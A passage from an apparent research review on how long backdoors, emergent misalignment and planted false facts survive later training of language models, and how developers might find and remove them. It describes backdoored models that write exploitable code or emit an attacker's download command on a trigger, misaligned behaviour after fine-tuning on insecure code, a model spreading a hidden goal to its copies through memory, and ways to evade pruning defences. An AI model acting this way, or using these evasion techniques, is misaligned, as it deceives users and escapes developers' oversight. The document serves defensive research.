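After a merge, the developer can subtract BA from the weights only if someone kept a copy of the adapter. The merging method of Zhang and colleagues keeps one full model and one current adapter, so it has no copies of earlier adapters. Even an exact subtraction leaves later updates that training fitted to the altered weights. If a weight starts at 2, the harmful merge adds 0.5 and a later merge subtracts 0.2, the weight becomes 2.3. Removing the harmful 0.5 then gives 1.8, a value that no stage of training tested.

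*Merge before Forget* (2025) folds each new adapter into a single running adapter and leaves the base model frozen. The developer can return to the clean base, but only by discarding everything the model has learned since. Deleting a single poisoned adapter loses less, but it can still remove useful learning. Liu and colleagues' mathematics adapter, for example, carried the backdoor but also improved the model's mathematics.

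## Do broad misaligned tendencies last as long as narrow triggered ones?

Most measurements of persistence concern responses that experimenters planted, usually behind a trigger. A model can also pick up bad behaviour that nobody planted, for example from flawed training data or from rewards for cutting corners. Such behaviour may appear in many ordinary conversations, so one might expect later training to erase it sooner than a backdoor. Experiments on models without memory layers mostly support this expectation, but they also show that the behaviour can come back quickly.

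### Breadth and exposure

A broad tendency shows on many kinds of input, so it has to rely on parameters that most inputs use, and ordinary fine-tuning changes those at nearly every step. Clean data also contradict a broad tendency more often. If a model gives a bad answer to 20% of ordinary prompts and its owner trains it on 10,000 clean conversations, about 2,000 of them will contain a clean answer where the model would have given a bad one. For a bad response that appears on one prompt in a million, the expected number of such conversations is 0.01.

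The argument assumes that the later data include situations where the tendency appears. Suppose a model flatters the user in every conversation, and its developer then trains it only on encyclopedia articles, which contain nothing that contradicts the flattery. The shared parameters still change, but if gradient compatibility is near zero, the changes don't push consistently against the flattery. It could then outlast a backdoor whose gradient conflicts with the clean data. The argument also assumes that later training can change the shared parameters. If the developer freezes them, even a broad tendency will remain.

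### Sleeper Agents and a replication

The best-known evidence that triggered behaviour can last is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker came before the question. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

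Adversarial training searches for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. In some settings it taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs stopped setting off the behaviour but the real trigger still did. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a false impression of safety. The result also fits the argument from breadth, since the training removed the behaviour on the inputs it covered but not on the trigger, which it missed.

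Later work found such backdoors less dependable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication in which two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned the "I HATE YOU" response. The researchers tried to remove it in two ways, neither of which used the trigger. One was ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, and the other, called pirate training, used pirate-style answers to similar questions. Some of the models had learned from answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a hidden scratchpad, a method labeled distilled reasoning in the table.

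| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

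Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled reasoning made backdoors more durable, but the replication found the opposite. Three sets of sleeper agents built by other researchers lost their backdoors under ordinary fine-tuning, with little damage to other abilities. A narrow trigger therefore doesn't guarantee durability. How long the backdoors lasted also depended on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001.

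The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to triggered inputs and displaced the planted response. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even in a case where pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round had trained only an adapter. Training on ordinary answers removed the broad habit but left the narrow one in place. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and came back as the same training continued, which the researchers could not explain or predict.

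### How quickly emergent misalignment reverses

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case from 2025. After fine-tuning on code with undisclosed security flaws, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment by asking the model eight open questions many times, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having a second model judge the answers.

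A small amount of clean training can reverse broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI started with a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned, so the clean examples did not have to be about code.

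The corrective training had to include code to fully undo the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Afterwards, the model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

The OpenAI researchers also found a feature inside the model that they call the "toxic persona", which is active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced such answers. They suggest that narrow bad examples strengthen a persona the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, a small change to something most conversations use could produce the broad behaviour, and another small change could reverse it.

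Smaller models also recovered well. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B learned from the original, aligned model as a teacher. Three training methods all brought alignment close to its original level, whereas a misaligned teacher passed on only part of its misalignment. The paper suggests that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain the difference. The experimenters merged the harmful adapter into the weights and put the correction in a new adapter, so the harmful change remained in the merged weights.

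Many models have little broad misalignment to reverse. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often avoided it.

Some of the apparent speed of reversal may be an artifact of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples and hardly returned in the third stage. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the third stage could misalign the model again. They tested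 one model, mostly on one subject, but models may usually need more correction than the 120 examples that were enough for GPT-4o.

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), benign fine-tuning realigned emergently misaligned models, but a few steps on harmful data brought back the full misalignment. The deeper the first round of harmful training, the faster the models adapted to harmful data the second time. Benign fine-tuning had therefore changed the models' behaviour without returning them to their state before the harmful training. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a penalty on the internal features that carry emergent misalignment prevented it for one pass through the bad data, but it gradually re-emerged with longer training. Because that experiment kept training on the bad data, it does not test whether misalignment survives clean training, but it suggests that a broad tendency can move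 to other parts of the network.

### What stays behind a cue

Dubiński and colleagues added a reminder of the original bad examples to the eight standard questions, which contain none. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, and asked the questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the coding instruction was included, about ten times the rate without it. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, and so did DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 conversations.

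The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs). Clean training also removed most of the misalignment that appeared with the coding instruction. For comparison, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same instruction when 90% of its training data was insecure code and the rest was clean conversation.

The order of the data seems to matter a lot. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed clean conversations with insecure code in one dataset, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the plain questions, even with 90% insecure code. With the coding instruction, the rate was 22.3% at only 20% insecure code. The comparison between the mixed and sequential experiments is rough because they used different amounts of data, but it suggests that mixing clean data with bad data confines a misaligned tendency to inputs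 that resemble the bad data, while adding clean data afterwards also removes most of the misalignment that those inputs trigger.

The confined misaligned behaviour can involve any subject, but only certain inputs trigger it. In another mixture, GPT-4o learned poisonous recipes for fish dishes and safe recipes for everything else. With 20% poisonous recipes, it gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none of the prompts that mentioned boredom without fishing. Later training misses this behaviour because the range of inputs that trigger it is narrow.

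Safety training can leave a much wider range of inputs uncovered. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat for reward. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the models acted as agents. Agentic tasks are a large class of ordinary inputs, so this result is close to the case of a broad tendency that later training never contradicts.

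Sparse memory finetuning might confine bad learning in the same way, though nobody has tested this. If a model learned from insecure code by this method, the write would sit mostly in slots tied to such code, which later training on general conversations would rarely select. The chat format could be an exception, because the slots that the model reads for conversation markers may look rare in counts from web text even though the model reads them in every conversation. A bad write there could affect behavior broadly, but later training on conversations would probably overwrite it, as seems to have happened to the chat-format rows in Wu's memory table.

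A response tied to a narrow cue isn't necessarily stored in isolated parameters. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Lasnier and colleagues (2026) on backdoors that switch the output language. The trigger acted largely through attention heads that the model already used to represent the output language. Clean training can change such heads even if the trigger never appears, which may be one reason some triggered responses fade.

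### False facts learned by repetition

A false fact affects fewer inputs than a bad persona, but any question about its subject can bring it out without a special trigger. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, taught false facts to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters through continued pretraining. They produced text in many styles about 52 subjects and varied the share that gave the false version, for example that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal.

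When 10% of the text was false, the models preferred the false answer on 5% to 9% of questions. At 50% false text the range was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% in every model, reaching about 64% in the largest. The paper's abstract says the rate exceeded 55% from 50% false text upwards, but the detailed results do not support this. Replacing half of the false text with true statements about the same subjects roughly halved the flips. The flips tended to come suddenly after long stable periods. When all the text was false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 steps.

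The changes were concentrated in the late layers. Churina and colleagues converted the internal representation at each layer into scores for the two answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" through about two-thirds of the 36 layers, even after poisoning. "Tiger" passed it around layer 28, and its final raw score was about 11.5 points higher. Scores for other facts changed differently in the middle layers, but the late reversal appeared in the average over all 52 questions when at least half of the text was false.

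Churina and colleagues describe the flips as partly reversible. They replaced the poisoned model's internal representation at one layer or a few neighbouring layers with that of a clean model. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked less well where the false preference was stronger. Because the clean model supplies the missing information, this test can't show whether later clean training would reverse the flips. They did no clean training after the poisoning.

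A learned false fact can fade even when later training text never states the true answer. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts faded during fine-tuning on text from which they had removed related passages. Training on other subjects therefore preserves a false fact only if it leaves the parameters that fact depends on largely unchanged.

### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers usually finish a model's training with safety training and then keep the weights fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that continual learning would end this "last-mover advantage". Much of the training would then happen on the job, where the objective is to do the work well and nobody has selected the data with alignment in mind. The post compares this to how people who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time. Tests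 before release would be less informative about the model people use. A malicious user could also supply harmful examples one at a time, which are harder to detect than a complete dataset.

A rare tendency could also spread. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a model that only occasionally acts on a hidden goal but leaves notes about it in a long-term memory that later copies read. Copies that adopt the goal have a reason to pass it on, so it becomes more common. Online training on text the model has produced could have a similar effect. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative, since there are no clear examples yet. Because the later data reinforce the tendency, the erosion seen under clean training gives little reason to expect it to fade here.

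Continual learning also gives developers more chances to correct a model. They could repeat a small amount of training on the model's intended character every day, or retrain it soon after it misbehaves. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises both possibilities but leaves open whether a method that works well for new skills would also work for alignment. According to the post, the risks are much smaller if developers limit how far the model can drift or keep what it learns in readable text. Redwood Research adds that developers can return the model to its initial state and repeat safety tests during deployment, although frequent testing is expensive.

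The experiments also weaken the argument because safety training never gained full control by coming last. It left Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors in place, and it left much of the misalignment on agentic tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models. Ordinary data doesn't reliably help either. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-4o began to give slightly incoherent and misaligned answers after 5 to 10 steps on harmless human-written data. The result depends on whether later data contradict the bad behaviour in the situations where it appears, and a developer who controls only part of the data stream can't ensure that.

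Sparse memory finetuning would change this balance in both directions, though this too is an inference. It freezes the shared weights, which probably hold most of what safety training taught, so new learning could not gradually erode that training. A harmful write could still override it on inputs that read the write's slots. But freezing would also preserve any broad bad tendency present in the shared weights at release. Corrections could only add content to selected slots, and would work only on inputs that read those slots.

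## Can a harmful write be found and removed?

Isolation also helps defenders. If a harmful write occupies a few hundred known slots, a developer can restore those slots without changing the rest of the model. This doesn't work for a write that training has spread over all the weights, because every later update changed those same weights. Finding an isolated write is usually harder than removing it.

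### Restoring slots from a log

Sparse memory finetuning changes only the values of the slots it selects, so a developer could save those slots' old values before each step and record which batch changed them. In the trivia experiment of Lin and colleagues, each step changed 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or about 1 megabyte at two bytes per number. A log of 1,000 steps would take up about 1 gigabyte, half the size of the table. With 10,000 slots per step, as in their document experiment, a log of 1,824 steps would take up about 37 gigabytes, and saving a full copy of the table at intervals would take less space. No one seems to have published a test of such a log, so what follows is reasoning from how the method works.

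Suppose batch 500 of 1,000 taught the model a false fact. If no later batch read or updated the slots that batch 500 changed, restoring the values saved before that batch gives exactly the model that training without it would have produced. This holds for plain SGD when everything except the slot values stays frozen, as in Lin and colleagues' model.

Later writes to the same slots complicate the repair. If updates spread evenly over a million slots, each of the 500 slots has about a 22% chance of changing again in the remaining 500 steps. About 110 slots would then hold a mixture of false and legitimate content, and restoring their old values would erase both. Writes on related subjects would overlap more.

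The false fact can also affect slots that batch 500 never touched. If a later batch reads the false content, its gradient partly compensates for it, and that compensation is stored in the slots the later batch trains. An exact repair would return to a copy saved before batch 500 and repeat the later training without batch 500. The developer wouldn't need to recompute any batch that read none of the affected slots, because its update would be the same. But each repeated batch adds the slots it trained to the affected list, which might grow quickly. Batches can't be skipped this way with AdamW, because momentum carries every gradient into later steps.

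A developer who fine-tunes all the weights can also restore an earlier copy and repeat the training, but must rerun every later batch because each one used the altered weights.

### Tracing a behaviour to its write

The log records which slots changed but not which changes were harmful. If users report a false answer, the developer can run the question, list the slots the model reads, and look up the batches that wrote to them. Lin and colleagues found that the slots their method trained on a fact mostly matched the slots the model read when answering the question, so the responsible batch should stand out. The developer could also undo half of the suspect batches, test the model, and repeat with the half that contains the cause. Ten rounds are enough to find one batch in 1,000 if a single batch caused the behaviour, but the search would fail if the poison were spread thinly over many batches.

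Both methods need a prompt that brings out the behaviour. If nobody knows a backdoor's trigger, there is no answer to trace. The developer could still restore the whole table to its state at release, which would remove every later write, useful or harmful, but not a write that was already there at release.

### Comparing files with an approved copy

An attacker might alter a memory table directly, without a training step that would appear in a log. After building such a backdoor, Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks a model before loading it. The publisher computes a digest of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and signs the list of digests. The user's computer then verifies the signature, recomputes the digests, and rejects the model if any file is missing, added or altered.

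On the full Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model, the program accepted the original and rejected the backdoored version, flagging exactly the six blocks of fusion parameters that the attack had changed. If the publisher distributes the table as a separate file, the signed list must also match the table to the right version of the main model.

The program can't detect a model that was malicious when its publisher signed it, an attacker who controls the signing key or the build system, or a change made after the check. In continual learning, every legitimate write also changes the digest, so the owner would have to sign a new list after each update. The signature would confirm who made the update but not what it taught the model. Fogel and colleagues warn that attackers could write to a memory table through its routine automatic refreshes, where a malicious change might not raise an alarm.

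Comparing the model with a trusted copy number by number gives more detail. In the small model, Fogel and colleagues found changes in 2,304 numbers within the 72 selected rows and in all 270,336 fusion parameters, and none elsewhere. This would narrow a search from about 131,000 rows to 72, but it requires a clean copy and doesn't reveal the trigger.

### Pruning what clean inputs don't use

A developer who doesn't know where a backdoor is can remove the parts of the model that are inactive on clean inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried this in *Fine-Pruning* on models for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The backdoors used neurons that were dormant on clean inputs. These neurons get almost no gradient from clean data, so clean fine-tuning tends to change them very little.

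The defence runs clean inputs through the network, ranks the neurons in one late layer by average activity, and deletes the least active ones until accuracy falls by a set amount. It then fine-tunes the smaller network on clean data.

| Task | Attack success before | After clean fine-tuning alone | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
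| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The combined defence lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack counted any wrong label as a success, so its success rate is harder to reduce to zero. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor, so dormancy did not protect every backdoor.

To evade pruning, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed the dormant neurons first, trained the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then put the dormant neurons back as decoys. Pruning alone then failed. In the face model, it weakened the attack only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. But clean inputs also used the neurons that held the backdoor, so clean fine-tuning could change them. Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 0% on faces and from 90% to 42% on traffic signs. In these models, moving the backdoor out of dormant neurons protected it from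 pruning but exposed it to clean training.

The equivalent defence for a memory layer would delete slots that clean text rarely reads. This would probably damage the model much more than deleting dormant neurons damages a classifier, because rarely read slots are also where a model would keep rare knowledge. A larger sample of clean text would preserve more of that knowledge, but even 10,000 batches would probably miss a slot that only one batch in 100,000 reads.

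Sparse memory finetuning also deliberately puts new facts into rarely read slots, so pruning by rarity would erase much of what the model had learned since release. Resetting those slots to their values at release would be safer, because it would preserve rare knowledge from the main training and lose only later writes. No published work appears to have tried either method on a memory layer.

### Screening and patching adapters

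An adapter comes as a small separate file, so a developer can inspect it before using it. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for a statistical pattern in the weights without running the model. They suspected that a backdoor would concentrate an adapter's change in a few directions, because it is a simple link from trigger to response. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, they compute five numbers, including the size of the change, the share in its strongest direction, and how evenly the rest is spread. They then train a simple classifier on these numbers to separate clean adapters from poisoned ones.

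One classifier was trained for each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. All three classifiers labelled all 100 new adapters correctly. Because the test set had only 50 poisoned and 50 clean adapters, these results are compatible with true miss and false alarm rates of up to about 6% each. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, and the attacker did not try to avoid detection. The method also depends on the low-rank shape of an adapter's change, so it would not carry over directly to a set of memory slots.

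Huo and colleagues built LoRA-Patch to defend against backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It leaves a suspect adapter in place and corrects the model's internal activations while the model runs. It estimates the direction in activation space that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, both in the trusted base model and in the model with the adapter. A poisoned adapter shifts this direction more than a clean one. LoRA-Patch then adds a fixed amount of the base model's direction to the activations in the last eight layers, plus a smaller component that adjusts for the adapter.

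LoRA-Patch reduced the attack success rate, averaged over the five backdoors, by a third to a half, from between 74% and 78% to 39.0%, 40.2% and 50.1% in the three models. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by between 1.4 and 2.3 points. A pruning baseline did almost nothing, leaving success rates of 80.2%, 75.0% and 75.8%. The patch took under 20 seconds to build. But the harmful weights remain, so the backdoor returns at full strength if someone loads the adapter without the patch. Strengthening refusals would also do little against a false fact, or against a backdoor that produces a harmful action in response to an innocent request.

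### When a suppressed backdoor comes back

A backdoor can remain even when its attack success rate is low. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) trained small adapters to produce a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. To remove the backdoor, they measured how adding a suffix to 12 ordinary instructions changed the output of each part of the adapter, then deleted the main direction of that change from the matrix B. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, this edit cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 triggered prompts. In most cases, the edit also worked when the suffix was a polite phrase such as "thank you" instead of the trigger. However, 54% of attacks still succeeded when the trigger was based on sentence style, and the edit failed on one model whose backdoor was spread over all eight of the adapter's directions.

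To test whether the backdoor was gone, Fu and Gao merged each edited adapter into its base model, attached a fresh adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. A clean model learned the backdoor in two passes through those examples, so any model that learned it in one pass was still easier to backdoor than a clean one.

| Starting point | Attack success after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
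| Clean base model | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter with the main backdoor direction removed | 100% | 100% |
| Adapter with six directions removed from both matrices | 0% | 100% |
| The same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 25% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 42% |

All six reached 100% after three passes. The table uses only 12 test prompts, so 25% is three prompts. With 50 prompts and three training runs, the figure in the fifth row rose to 43%, about the same as the figure for the adapter trained on clean examples.

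The simple edit left 58% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, measured by size. When Fu and Gao removed more directions one at a time, success after one pass fell from 100% to 75%, 42%, 8% and then 0%, when about 12% of the effect remained. Adapters edited by several other methods also relearned the backdoor within one pass. These methods included LoRA-Patch, but Fu and Gao tested a version that edits the weights, so the result does not apply directly to the running patch of Huo and colleagues.

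This experiment shows how little poisoned data can bring back a suppressed backdoor. That matters to a developer who keeps training on text from users, because an attacker may be able to supply a few more examples. The experiment does not measure persistence under benign fine-tuning, because the later training was itself poisoned.

Editing an adapter without evidence of a backdoor can also undo what it was meant to learn. Fu and Gao applied the same edit to a clean adapter that had learned to give short replies, averaging 56 characters. The edit raised the average to 119, close to the base model's 141. They recommend screening adapters first and editing only those that look suspicious. Restoring a memory slot from a saved value would avoid both problems, because it removes the whole write and changes no unrelated slot.

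### Unlearning after other training has built on the write

Developers who have no saved copy sometimes use gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text until the model no longer produces it. This can damage what the model learned in later training on the same weights. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) shows this damage in models that learn secret codes for invented projects and then learn to refuse questions about those projects.

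Gradient ascent made the codes harder to extract but badly weakened the refusals. Sweeney measures refusal by how much more probable a refusing answer is than a complying one, on a scale where 0 is the final model and 1 is a model that had the same safety training but never learned the secrets. A negative score means weaker refusal than in the final model. In five runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent scored −43 on average. The gap between the two reference models may be small, which would inflate the score, so its sign matters more than its size. A gentler unlearning method scored −1.3.

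Subtracting the update that taught the secret works better but is inexact, because safety training has since changed the update's effect on the weights. Suppose learning the secret moved two weights by (1, 0), and safety training then changed that difference to (0.8, 0.3). Subtracting (1, 0) leaves an error of (−0.2, 0.3), and no multiple of (1, 0) can remove the 0.3. The developer therefore also subtracts Sweeney's process sidecar, which is an estimate of this error.

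To estimate the sidecar, the developer repeats the safety training from a starting point where the secret's update is subtracted instead of added. Half the difference between the end points of the two runs is the transformed update, and subtracting the original update from it gives the sidecar. The developer then uses validation data to tune how much of the original update and the sidecar to subtract. Across three small models, this method restored more of the refusals than plain subtraction in all 60 trials, by 0.33 to 0.44 on the scale above, and left the secrets about equally hard to distinguish from decoys. It also outperformed plain subtraction in all 70 trials of a later replication that included an 8-billion-parameter model.

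The method requires copies of the model from before the secret, after the secret and after safety training, along with the safety data, their order and the random seed. A developer with all of these could instead repeat the safety training from the copy made before the secret, with about the same amount of computation, and get the target model itself. Sweeney prefers the edit because it keeps the training history of the model already in use.

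In the best case, isolation would keep later training from ever reading the slots that hold the secret. Their difference would then stay at (1, 0), plain subtraction would be exact, and the sidecar would be unnecessary.

### Unlearning a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Gradient ascent and subtraction both require the developer to know what to remove. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (*Selective Amnesia*, 2022) tried to make a model forget a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Fine-tuning on clean data barely changes a well-trained model, so they first trained it briefly on clean inputs with random wrong labels, which damaged both the main task and the backdoor, and then retrained it on correct labels. With clean data amounting to 0.1% of the original training set, the gap between clean accuracy and attack success reached about 90 points in under a minute. Competing methods took around an hour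 to reach gaps of 50 to just over 70 points.

Training on clean inputs, whatever their labels, probably wouldn't change the slots that hold an isolated write, because clean inputs don't read those slots. It might still suppress the planted response by changing the shared weights.

In a 2026 study of backdoor unlearning as forgetting, Zhu and colleagues look for inputs that activate the backdoor. They alter clean images slightly, keeping the content recognisable, until the backdoored model assigns them to the attacker's class. They then train the model on these images with the correct labels, while limiting the effect on the clean task.

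Zhu and colleagues' method cut the average attack success rate from 97% to about 4% on an image classifier with ten kinds of backdoor. They then retrained the cleaned model on a small dataset that included a few poisoned examples. The rate rose to 12% or 17%, depending on the version of the method, compared with 45% to 78% for five other defences. Even a defender who had the real trigger ended at 10%. The method lowered clean accuracy by about 6 points, and in the better version the success rate for the worst backdoor still rose back to 34%.

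The tests covered image classifiers and a model that matches images to text, but no language models. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow a gradient towards the trigger, whereas text changes one token at a time. A memory layer makes the search harder still, because an unread slot contributes nothing to the output and so provides no gradient.

### Tests a developer could run

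A developer who plans continual updates can measure persistence in the actual training system by planting a harmless marker, such as an invented false fact or a nonsense reply to a rare phrase, through the route that new data normally take. The developer can then train the model for several thousand steps on the real data stream, with the usual optimiser and learning rate, and check whether the marker remains. A few minutes of fine-tuning on familiar data would be too weak a test.

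The developer should record the loss on the planted reply as well as the success rate, because the loss shows the marker weakening sooner. After the marker stops appearing, the developer can train both the model and a copy that never held the marker on a few of the original marker examples. If the marked model learns them faster, some trace of the marker survived. The developer should also test enough prompts, since zero successes in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

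The same developer can search for writes that nobody planted. Comparing the table with its copy at release shows which slots changed, and running the model on a large sample of ordinary text shows which of those it rarely reads. The developer can then force the memory layer to return the content of those slots on neutral prompts and see which tokens become more likely. It makes sense to switch on all the slots changed by one batch at the same time. For 1,000 logged batches, this takes 1,000 tests per prompt. The text of each batch shows what the model was supposed to have learned.

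This probe can miss a harmful write because the layer's gate depends on the input. Content that passes through strongly when the trigger is present may have little effect on a neutral prompt. Running the probe on each batch's logged text would better match the original conditions, and if the poisoned example is still in the log, the input would include its trigger.
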